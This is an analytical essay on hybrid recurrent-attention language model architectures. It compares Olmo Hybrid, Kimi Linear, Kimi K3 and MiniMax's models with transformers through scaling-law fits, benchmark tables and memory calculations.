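Hybrids are in a better position than pure recurrent models because they can use nearly all of these improvements in their remaining attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combined recurrent layers with latent attention, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describe a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the latent attention layers. Recurrent layers can still reduce the number of layers that need a cache or an indexer, but removing three quarters of the cache saves only about 0.7 gigabytes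 when the whole cache takes 0.89 gigabytes, compared with 246 when it takes 328.

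## Do hybrids beat transformers when all else is held equal?

Hybrids beat transformers in most matched experiments, and a transformer would need about 1.5 to 2 times the training compute to match them. The gain looks more like a constant factor than a better scaling exponent. Its size is uncertain because the largest experiments varied more than the architecture, and the most detailed one compared recurrent layers mainly with sliding-window attention, not full attention.

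### Olmo 3 with recurrent layers

Ai2's Olmo 3 7B is a transformer with full attention in a quarter of its layers and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens in the rest. For *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept the full-attention layers, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. They let β rise to 2, the change that allows a delta-rule layer to swap stored values. They also cut the heads per layer from 32 to 30 because the recurrent layers need more parameters. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and trained slightly faster.

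The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Both models use about the same computation per token, so these savings are compute-equivalent gains of 1.5 (1/0.65) and 2.0 (1/0.51). The gain measured by loss is probably more reliable, because loss changes smoothly during training while an MMLU score can jump, as it did for Nvidia's Mamba-2.

Other results were mixed after pre-training. The hybrid led 27.0 to 23.3 in mathematics but trailed 17.1 to 19.6 on code. After further training on selected data, it led in all five areas that Ai2 tracks, though by only 0.8 points on code.

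The two models also differed in training data and learning-rate schedule, according to Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. The hybrid trained on the improved data mix that Ai2 had made for its larger Olmo 3 32B. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends in preliminary runs with the older mix, but those runs covered only the beginning of training, so better data may explain part of the saving.

### The long-text scores

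Ai2's headline result for long texts is a 14.1-point lead at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks. The lead reflects two changes. Olmo 3 marks each token's position with an encoding it learned on shorter texts. The YaRN method stretches this encoding to cover longer texts, while DroPE removes it late in training.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
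| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

When both models use YaRN, the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 6.0 points at 64,000 tokens. Removing the hybrid's position encoding adds another 8.1 points to its lead, but Merrill and colleagues give no score for Olmo 3 with the same change.

Olmo 3 might well also have gained from leaving the position encoding out of its full-attention layers. When Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in a small transformer with short windows, its performance on long texts improved substantially (*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*).

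They also found that models with large windows learn long-range retrieval more slowly. A model with a window of 2,048 tokens can predict most words from nearby text, so training does little to make its full-attention layers search further back. Models with windows of 128 tokens learned to search further back sooner. Olmo 3's window is twice the size of the largest in these experiments, so Olmo 3 may be a weak baseline for long texts. But longer training mostly closed the gap, and Olmo 3 had trained on about 870 tokens per parameter, near the top of the range that Qiao and colleagues tested.

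### Is the gain in the exponent?

Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNets and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, all with the same data and optimiser settings. They measured each model's loss after five amounts of training, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When they fitted all five constants separately for each design, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The two exponents combine into a single exponent for compute, αβ/(α + β), which comes to about 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid. If the difference is real at all, it favours the transformer.

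They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design to make the other constants easier to compare. The hybrid's B was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, and the uncertainty ranges didn't overlap. With everything else equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22)). This is the paper's strongest statistical evidence, and it supports a constant-factor advantage.

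The paper nevertheless projects a saving that grows with size, from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. These savings are for reaching a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small experiments. According to the fitted coefficients, a transformer with 70 billion parameters would reach that loss after about 10 billion tokens, or one token for every seven parameters. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the 1.9-fold figure applies to a training run that no developer would choose.

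At a more realistic budget of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the estimated saving depends almost entirely on how the constants are fitted. The separate fit implies a saving of more than twofold, while the fit with fixed exponents implies almost none. The two fits disagree because of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. E is 0.05 lower for the hybrid than for the transformer in the separate fit but about 0.03 higher with fixed exponents. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid's apparent advantage in E was an artifact of the separate fit. Small errors in E hardly matter for small models, but they dominate the comparison once the other terms in the loss have shrunk.

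The full-size models help somewhat in choosing between the fits. With fixed exponents, the formula predicts almost the same final loss for Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. The actual losses were 2.17 for Olmo 3 7B and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid, which trained on slightly fewer tokens. The hybrid's advantage therefore seems to have lasted to 7 billion parameters, unless its better data produced the gap, but this isn't evidence that the advantage grows with scale.

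### Which designs did best?

The same experiments included hybrids with Mamba-2 layers. The table shows average scores on mathematics, code and question answering. Scores are in bits per byte, a version of the loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and lower scores are better.

| Design | 60 million parameters | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet | 1.077 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
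| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid, Mamba-2 | 1.130 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

The ranking in the last column holds only at 1 billion parameters. The transformer came last at 60 million and fourth at 760 million, then passed the Mamba-2 hybrid at 1 billion. The best hybrid's lead over the transformer fell from 6.8% at the smallest size to 4.0% and then 1.9%. Each design was run only once at each size, so the 1.9% figure may be partly luck, but the downward trend gives little reason to expect the lead to grow at larger sizes.

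The model sizes are also nominal. Merrill and colleagues gave all designs the same number of layers and the same width, but recurrent layers have more parameters, so the hybrid listed at 760 million parameters has 948 million. This gives the hybrids an advantage in the table, though the fitted scaling laws use the exact counts.

The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the ratio of recurrent to attention layers. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with one, three or seven DeltaNet layers for each attention layer scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675, while switching from DeltaNet to Mamba-2 at three to one lowered the score by 0.029. But the Mamba-2 hybrid's low ranking may not hold for larger models, since Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter hybrid used Mamba-2 layers and beat the transformer it was compared with on all twelve standard tests.

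### Does the theory explain the gain?

Merrill and colleagues argue that hybrids learn faster because they can solve more kinds of problems. Their main example is a short program that stores a long list of zeros and ones, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables many times, and then looks up the entry at one variable's position. The swaps require state tracking and the lookup requires recall. They prove that a hybrid can do both for any length, that a pure recurrent model can't, and that a transformer can't either if a common conjecture in complexity theory holds.

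Small four-layer models behaved as the proof suggests. With 128 swaps and 128 list entries, the best hybrid answered 100% of questions correctly, the best recurrent model 64%, and the best transformer 54%. Guessing gives about 50%.

To connect this with ordinary text, they treat language as a large collection of separate skills, some common and most rare. A model that can't express a skill exactly may still approximate it by memorising many cases, but this takes more examples, so a more expressive design learns more skills from the same text. In their mathematical version, greater expressiveness can lower B but leaves the exponents unchanged, which matches the fitted scaling laws.

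Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that one of their experiments may conflict with their theory. When they limited β to 1, the hybrid's accuracy on the swap-and-lookup task fell from 100% to 57%. The same limit made almost no difference on ordinary text, where the 1-billion-parameter hybrid scored 0.667 with it and 0.669 without it. Swapping stored values therefore can't explain why the hybrid is better at language.

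Another possible explanation for the hybrid's gain is more stable training. During the 7-billion-parameter runs, Olmo 3 had increasingly frequent spikes in the size of its unscaled parameter updates, while the hybrid had fewer spikes and their frequency stayed flat. If stability accounts for much of the gain, transformer developers might get some of it by stabilizing training in other ways.

### Kimi Linear and full attention

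Kimi Linear compares hybrids with a baseline that has full attention in every layer, a comparison missing from Ai2's work. Zhang and colleagues trained all the models on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. The baseline used latent attention throughout, and the hybrids combined it with recurrent layers.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the full-attention model scored 47.2, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid 47.9 and Kimi Linear 51.0. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which used Ai2's kind of recurrent layer but without the wider range for β, led full attention by only 0.7 points. Most of Kimi Linear's lead therefore came from Kimi Delta Attention's finer control of decay rather than from hybridisation itself.

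Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear also won on long texts and in reinforcement learning. It scored 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens while running about four times as fast as full attention, and at a million tokens it generated text about six times as fast. Moonshot designed both Kimi Linear and the experiment, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the result makes it less likely that Olmo Hybrid won only because sliding windows had weakened Olmo 3.

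Ye and colleagues prove that linear-attention layers can't replace full attention in chained lookups, which seems to count against hybrids. They conclude from the proof that linear layers bring no substantial gain in performance. That doesn't follow for language modelling in general, and they say the practical implications need testing.

The theorem also has little bearing on Ai2's comparison. Ye and colleagues say a sliding window works much like a recurrent layer, and Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid have the same number of full-attention layers. The limit on chained lookups should therefore be about the same for both.

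### Experiments that found less

Qiao and colleagues compared a full-attention transformer with six hybrids in which half the layers used full attention. In the remaining layers, three hybrids used sliding-window attention, and one each used Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The researchers trained all seven designs at four sizes from 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

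The fitted loss curves of all seven designs nearly overlapped. The designs differed widely on a measure of long-text ability early in training, but these gaps closed as training continued. Restricting the recurrent layers of finished models to about 2,048 tokens of context barely changed long-text performance, while restricting the full-attention layers in the same way damaged it badly. These results cast doubt on Merrill and colleagues' view that the recurrent layers themselves produced Olmo Hybrid's long-text gains.

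The overlapping curves are weaker evidence against a gain in training efficiency. Olmo Hybrid's final loss was only 1.4% below Olmo 3's, a difference that is easy to miss on a chart. The hybrids also used full attention in half their layers rather than a quarter, and the researchers trained no recurrent hybrid above 104 million parameters.

In a Meta-affiliated comparison of models with up to 3 billion parameters, Bae and colleagues found that hybrids beat pure transformers and pure Mambas by up to 2.9% in accuracy, and also beat transformers with sliding windows. They gave every 1-billion-parameter model the same budget of 4.5 × 10^20 operations and trained on passages of 8,000 tokens. Hybrids that ran attention and Mamba side by side within a layer offered the best balance of quality and speed.

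Part of this advantage probably comes from using less compute per token, as with xLSTM, so it would vary with the length of the training passages. Bae and colleagues also found that the hybrids' compute-scaling slope fell between those of the transformer and Mamba, so there is no sign that hybrids scale better with compute than both.

### Tuning and model size

Unequal tuning could bias these results in either direction. Ai2 took most of Olmo Hybrid's settings from Olmo 3, which should have favoured the transformer, so the hybrid's lead in pre-training is more impressive.

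Later training shows how much inherited settings can matter. Ai2 turned the hybrid into an assistant using Olmo 3's recipe with few changes. After training on reasoning examples, the hybrid led Olmo 3 on MMLU by 80.5 to 74.9 but trailed on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 66.2 to 69.6. After the last stage, which produced a model that answers without reasoning first, it trailed on AIME by 10.1 to 23.5. Merrill and colleagues expect data adapted to the hybrid to help, but this is untested, and the hybrid's lead in pre-training has not yet carried over to mathematical reasoning.

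The hybrid also had a software problem. Its scores dropped sharply unless Ai2 turned off an optimisation that compiles the model's code, probably because small rounding errors build up as the state passes from token to token. With the optimisation off, the hybrid generated text at roughly half to nine tenths of Olmo 3's speed. Storing the state at higher precision brought the scores back to a similar level with the optimisation on, so it looks like better software can fix the problem.

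The effect of size is harder to test. The largest matched pairs of models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, or 48 billion with 3 billion active. Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison near the scale of Kimi K3, presumably because it would mean paying to train a second leading model just for the comparison.

### How does the gain compare with the transformer's own?

The best-supported estimate of the gain is 1.5-fold, based on Olmo Hybrid's loss. The twofold gain on MMLU is an optimistic estimate. If training budgets double every six months, they grow 1.5-fold in a little under four months.

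A developer would need about four successive 1.5-fold improvements, with no overlap between them, to match the transformer's gain of at least about fivefold over recurrent systems with attention. The transformer's gain over the plain LSTM also more than doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. The evidence that the hybrid's gain grows at all depends on a fitted constant, and which architecture that constant favors depends on the fitting method.

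## How far have hybrids got among the leading models?

Hybrids have reached the leading group of language models, but no known hybrid has taken first place. The most successful known hybrid, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked just behind the best closed models when it was released in July 2026, and well ahead of every other open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Only the companies that make the closed models ahead of it know whether those models are also hybrids.

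### From Jamba to Qwen3.5

The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, the first large commercial hybrid, in March 2024, less than four months after Gu and Dao published Mamba. The table lists the main releases from Jamba to Kimi K3. The layer counts exclude feed-forward layers, and most of the standings before K3 are the developers' own claims.

| Model | Developer and date | Total parameters (active per token) | Recurrent and attention layers | Standing at release |
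|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs, March 2024 | 52 billion (12 billion) | 28 and 4 | close to Mixtral, a mid-sized open model |
| Hunyuan TurboS | Tencent, early 2025 | 560 billion (56 billion) | 57 and 7 | in the top seven in a public vote between chatbots |
| Nemotron-H | Nvidia, spring 2025 | 56 billion (all) | 54 and 10 | close to Llama 3.1 70B |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, September 2025 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 36 and 12 | close to a larger Qwen3 model on some tests |
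| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, December 2025 | 32 billion (3 billion) | 23 and 6 | ahead of open models of similar size |
| Qwen3.5, largest open version | Alibaba, February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | 45 and 15 | among the stronger open models |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 2,780 billion (104 billion) | 69 and 24 | fourth on an independent index |

In early 2025, Tencent's hybrid model competed with well-known chatbots in a popular vote, despite having only seven attention layers. Voters reward style as well as ability, though, and rarely test recall over long texts.

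Attention's share of the layers in these hybrids rose from about an eighth in Jamba to about a quarter in Qwen3-Next and K3. The recurrent layers changed from Mamba to delta-rule layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found a median attention share of one quarter across seven models from 2026, and treats K3, released after the paper's predictions, as a successful test of them.

The models are hardly independent trials. K3 has the same layer pattern as Moonshot's own Kimi Linear, which is 58 times smaller, and laboratories read each other's papers. The ratio also made little difference in Ai2's small experiments. A quarter may simply be a safe choice that nobody has had a strong reason to change.

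### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and released the weights on 27 July. The model has 93 layers that mix information between tokens, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use latent attention. Each latent-attention layer follows three Kimi Delta Attention layers, except for an extra one at the end.

Moonshot had to change Kimi Delta Attention to make it fast enough at this size. When the software processes a block of tokens together, it divides by the accumulated decay factors. In Kimi Linear, a factor could fall so close to zero that dividing by it produced a number too large for the 16-bit format that the chip's matrix circuits use, so some of the work had to run on slower circuits.

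K3 keeps every decay factor above exp(−5), or about 0.0067, according to codepointer's reading of the published code in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Over a block of 16 tokens, the accumulated factor can't fall below exp(−80), so its reciprocal stays below about 6 × 10^34 and fits in the 16-bit format, which can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10^38. A layer can still discard nearly everything it has stored within two or three tokens, so the restriction probably does little harm.

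K3 also has no position encoding. Its attention layers get information about how far back a token is only indirectly, from the recurrent layers, whose decay gives recent tokens more weight. Moonshot therefore didn't have to adjust a position encoding to reach a context of a million tokens.

K3's recurrent layers save memory on long inputs. By codepointer's calculation, the 24 latent-attention layers store 27,648 bytes per token, and the 69 recurrent layers hold a fixed 222 MiB. A million tokens take about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 gigabytes if all 93 layers used latent attention. The saving can never exceed 93/24, or about 3.9-fold. Below about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than the all-attention version would.

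### How good was it?

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model's overall performance trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users will notice the gap. A company has little reason to understate its own product, so this is good evidence that K3 didn't take the lead.

K3 ranks in about the same place in independent results. It scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and came fourth of 580 models, codepointer reports. Models ahead of it included Fable 5, at 59.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 58.9. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.1. K3 also came first in WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages without knowing which model built them, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*.

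Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on 13 tests of reasoning and coding. K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three of them. The table shows two of those three, two others, and a test of web research.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
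| AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| SWE-Marathon, long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp, finding facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

K3 did worst on hard science questions, which are short, and did well on long documents and long tasks. If its recurrent layers were losing important details, one would expect the opposite. The SWE-Marathon comparison is not fully reliable, because Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot says may have lowered Fable 5's score. In the standard BrowseComp run, K3 compressed its history whenever that reached 300,000 tokens. But with the full million-token window and no compression, it scored 90.4, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

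Before K3, developers could reasonably worry that recurrent layers would become unstable or lose too much information in a model with more than a trillion parameters. K3 is the largest open-weight model by a wide margin, and neither problem kept it out of the leading group. Its scores can't show, however, that a transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, would have done worse.

### Where the factor of 2.5 comes from

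Moonshot claims that K3 improved overall scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, its July 2025 model. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains scaling efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute, so the claimed improvement is a compute-equivalent gain. If linear attention accounted for all of that gain, it would be larger than any gain in the matched experiments on hybrids.

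K2 had softmax attention in every layer (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026), but Moonshot also changed much else between the two models, so the difference between them doesn't all come from linear attention.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
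| Attention | latent attention in every layer | 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers, 24 gated latent-attention layers |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Width of the routed experts' input | 7,168 | 3,584 |
| Passing information up the layers | a running sum | attention residuals |
| Optimiser | Muon | Muon, applied to each attention head separately |

Moonshot credits the 2.5-fold efficiency gain to the combination of new attention layers, attention residuals, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes, as does the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). A year earlier, *Kimi K2* (2025) also looked beyond attention for efficiency, presenting its optimiser and synthetic data as ways to learn more from each token.

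Attention residuals change how each layer receives the output of earlier layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and later layers receive only the sum. By the ninetieth layer, the first layer's output is a small part of that sum. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and each layer uses attention scores to weight what it draws from each earlier block. This attention operates across the layers, not along the text, and a pure transformer could use it just as well.

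The technical report measures attention residuals separately. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that they improved loss and test results slightly but consistently, and added about 4% overhead in training and 2% in running the model. Neither arxiviq's detailed review of the report nor genaiassembling's explanation of the 2.5 figure in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives a similar measurement for Kimi Delta Attention. Genaiassembling attributes part of the gain to training methods but doesn't say how much.

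Work on smaller models is therefore the best guide to how much linear attention contributed. Zhang and colleagues estimated from scaling curves that Kimi Linear saved a factor of about 1.16 in training compute over a model with latent attention in every layer. If that held for K3, the other changes would have to supply a factor of about 2.2, or about 1.7 with the more favourable 1.5 from Olmo Hybrid. On a logarithmic scale, the hybrid design would account for 16% of the total under the first estimate and 44% under the second. The lower figure seems the better guess, since it comes from the same laboratory as K3 and involves the same kind of recurrent layer and the same baseline.

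K3's experts are only slightly sparser than K2's, with one routed expert in 56 used for each token compared with one in 48. As a share of all parameters, K3 is slightly less sparse, at 3.7% active compared with 3.1%. The bigger change may be that its routed experts work on a compressed version of each token, half as wide. Each expert therefore needs less compute, which leaves room for more of them. Raschka considers the method essentially the same as one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

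Scale also explains much of the improvement from K2 to K3. K3 uses 3.2 times as many parameters per token as K2, so if Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3 took about 3.2 times the compute. A 2.5-fold efficiency gain would make that equivalent to eight times K2's compute. More of that increase would come from the additional compute than from the efficiency gain.

### K3.1 Pro and the remaining attention layers

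In a hybrid, the few remaining attention layers account for most of the computation on long texts. Without retraining the models, Batista and colleagues restricted these layers to the first 256 tokens, a window of recent tokens and a selection of relevant passages. The smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested then generated text 1.26 times as fast at 64,000 tokens and 2.2 times as fast at 256,000. Its average accuracy on long-text tests stayed within half a point of the original's. On short texts, the restricted versions were slower.

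Moonshot built a similar saving into its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in late October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November. According to Raschka, the model keeps all 69 recurrent layers but uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24, where each query reads at most 2,048 earlier tokens.

With a million tokens of context, K3's attention layers read about 28 gigabytes of cache to generate one token. If K3.1 Pro's cache entries are the same size, its main attention reads about 57 megabytes, which is less than the recurrent layers' states take up. However, the indexers still scan the whole text, and the cache doesn't shrink.

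K3.1 Pro uses recurrence in three quarters of the layers in its text backbone and sparse attention in the rest, so it is no longer a hybrid of recurrent layers and full attention. Recurrence and sparse attention began as competing ways to reduce the resources that full attention needs.

Its quality is harder to judge. Nobody had independently checked Moonshot's results at launch, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an Austrian news report. Those results, as reported in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, give K3.1 Pro 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. On a test of computer-aided design, K3.1 Pro scored 92.7%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 96.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 95.9%.

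Moonshot also used far more compute for post-training, the phase after pre-training, than it had for K3, and this may entirely account for the higher scores. The scores suggest at most that sparse attention did no obvious damage. Prices fell by a third, from $3 to $2 per million input tokens and from $15 to $10 per million output tokens, according to the-geek.ru's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) and Moonshot's earlier announcement. Cheaper attention would help explain the cut, but so would competition.

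### How Kimi Delta Attention spread

Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention with Kimi Linear in October 2025 and used it in its flagship model nine months later. Other laboratories followed soon after.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* followed in November 2026, 13 months after the first publication. It has 36 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 12 full-attention layers, and also adopts attention residuals. It has the same number of layers, width and arrangement of experts as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but uses Moonshot's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, in place of Gated DeltaNet. Yandex trained it on 17.5 trillion tokens before extending its context, so it must have chosen the design before November and taken less than 13 months to copy it.

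Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been K3's nearest open competitor, used Kimi Delta Attention in GLM-5.3-Flash. Raschka describes the model as combining that with latent attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention. The model also has a widened form of the running sum between layers, an idea DeepSeek had used in V4. A direct competitor therefore had a working version within about a year. But the name "Flash" usually marks a smaller, faster model, so this isn't evidence that Z.ai would use the design in its largest one.

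Moonshot made K3's recurrent layers easy for others to copy. Along with the model, it released fast code for training and running these layers, and it contributed software to vLLM for reusing their saved states. Moonshot had itself borrowed K3's latent attention from DeepSeek.

Not every developer has adopted hybrids. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses compressed attention and has no recurrent layers. Meta's open model Muse Glimmer mixes local and global attention. MiniMax built a large hybrid before Moonshot did, but then returned to full attention.

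### What the closed models might contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have said little about the architecture of their strongest models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called it a transformer-style model and withheld further details, including its size, citing competition and safety. Anthropic wrote the same year that Claude 2 used a transformer architecture. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. None of the three seems to have published a layer-by-layer description of a leading model from 2026.

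A model described as a transformer may still have recurrent layers. Yandex calls its model a mixture-of-experts transformer and counts all 48 of its sequence layers as attention layers, although 36 of them are recurrent. Moonshot lists K3's recurrent layers under "attention-layer composition". If Google uses the word "transformer" as loosely, its description of Gemini as one would be consistent with a hybrid.

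The open models from OpenAI and Google slightly favour the view that both companies' main models are ordinary transformers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has full attention in 18 of its 36 layers and windowed attention in the others, and neither it nor Google's Gemma 4 has recurrent layers. This evidence is weak, because a company has good reason to leave its best ideas out of a model that anyone can inspect, and because the open models are much smaller than the main ones. Anthropic has released no open-weight models.

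So K3's narrow loss to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that transformers beat hybrids. The closed models may have won through more compute, better data or better post-training, and one of them may be a hybrid. They could also use a secret architecture much better than anything published, but a gap of two or three points on an index gives little reason to suspect that.

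## Why did MiniMax adopt linear attention and then drop it?

MiniMax adopted linear attention in January 2025 to reduce the computation needed to process very long texts. It returned to full attention in October 2025 because its hybrid of linear and full attention had trouble with multi-step reasoning and the software for running it was immature. In 2026 it switched to sparse attention. The return to full attention is weaker evidence against hybrids than it looks, because MiniMax never published measurements of the reasoning problem.

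| Model | Date | Total parameters (active per token) | Attention | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | 70 linear layers, 10 full | 4 million tokens |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | 70 linear layers, 10 full | 1 million |
| M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion (9.8 billion) | 62 full layers | 192,000 |
| M3 | mid-2026 | 428 billion (about 23 billion) | 57 sparse layers, 3 full | 1 million |

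### Seven linear layers for each full one

MiniMax wanted a model that could process a million tokens on one machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, according to *MiniMax-01* (2025). MiniMax-Text-01's 456 billion parameters take up 456 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which leaves about 184 gigabytes free. The model has as many layers, and as many keys and values per layer, as the 80-layer example in the first section, so full attention in every layer would have required a 328-gigabyte cache. With full attention in only every eighth layer, the cache takes 41 gigabytes, which fits.

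The other layers use Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention with a fixed decay. In tests with up to 7 billion parameters, models with only Lightning layers did about as well as transformers on most tasks but were bad at finding a fact hidden in a long text. MiniMax concluded that purely linear models were unsuitable as language models. Adding some full attention fixed the problem. At 3 billion parameters, the Lightning hybrid scored 98.0 on the hidden-fact test, while hybrids with sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens scored between 40.9 and 57.9.

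MiniMax then trained two 28-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, one hybrid and one with full attention, on a trillion tokens each. The hybrid did better on six of eight benchmarks, including BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, where it scored 32.2 and the full-attention model scored 28.2.

The scaling curves were less encouraging. With compute C apparently in petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^19 operations each), the fits were

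Full attention: loss = 3.7087 × C^(−0.0798)

Hybrid: loss = 3.4797 × C^(−0.0763)

The hybrid has the lower loss at any realistic compute budget, the result MiniMax emphasised. But full attention has the larger exponent, so on these curves the hybrid's compute-equivalent gain falls from 2.2 at 10^20 operations to 1.8 at 10^22, near the largest test run, and 1.5 at 10^24. The trend is uncertain because the fits leave out the loss that no amount of compute removes, and because every model used the same learning rate. Still, these experiments gave MiniMax no reason to expect the hybrid's advantage to grow.

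### Rounding errors in reinforcement learning

MiniMax turned the hybrid into a reasoning model, M1, through further pre-training and reinforcement learning. Generating text with less computation helps because the model produces many long answers during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needed about a quarter as many operations as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

But M1's rewards stopped rising. Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to write answers and another to update the model. The size of an update depends on how far a token's probability has moved since the model wrote it. If the first program computes a probability of 0.50 and the second computes 0.40 with the model unchanged, the update is calculated as if the probability had fallen by 20%. For M1, the two programs' probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9. MiniMax traced most of the error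 to the output layer, and using 32-bit numbers there raised the correlation to about 0.99.

Every language model has an output layer, so this is weak evidence against linear attention. MiniMax hadn't seen the problem in smaller full-attention models, but those also weren't mixture-of-experts models. A separate instability is more likely to come from the linear layers. Training sometimes broke down when MiniMax lengthened the training texts too quickly, and MiniMax attributed this to Lightning Attention's decay rates differing between early and late layers. Lengthening the texts in four stages helped.

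M1 also handled long texts well. On a test that required picking out one of several similar items in 128,000 tokens, the version with the larger reasoning budget scored 73.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.8, OpenAI's o3 scored 56.5, and an updated DeepSeek R1 scored 51.5.

### Why M2 went back to full attention

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). When MiniMax developed Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks then in use, such as MMLU and MATH. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which the result of one step determines what to look up next. MiniMax built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun didn't know whether the tests would still predict real performance in even larger models.

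Ordinary benchmarks can miss such a weakness. If a full-attention model gets each lookup right 99% of the time and a hybrid 95%, they differ by only four points on questions that need one lookup. On questions that need eight, the full-attention model succeeds 92% of the time and the hybrid 66%. Tests on small models can't show this difference because small models fail long problems anyway. In MiniMax's 28-billion-parameter comparison, the hybrid scored 6.8 on MATH and the full-attention model 4.6, and scores that low are weak evidence of how well either model handles long chains of reasoning. Small experiments seem to have missed the hybrid's defect, much as small LSTM experiments had understated the transformer's advantage.

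It's impossible to say how serious the defect was. The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats the claim about multi-hop reasoning but gives no scores for the Lightning hybrid. MiniMax also never reported training a full-attention version of its 456-billion-parameter model. M2 can't substitute for one because it has about a fifth as many active parameters and was trained on different data.

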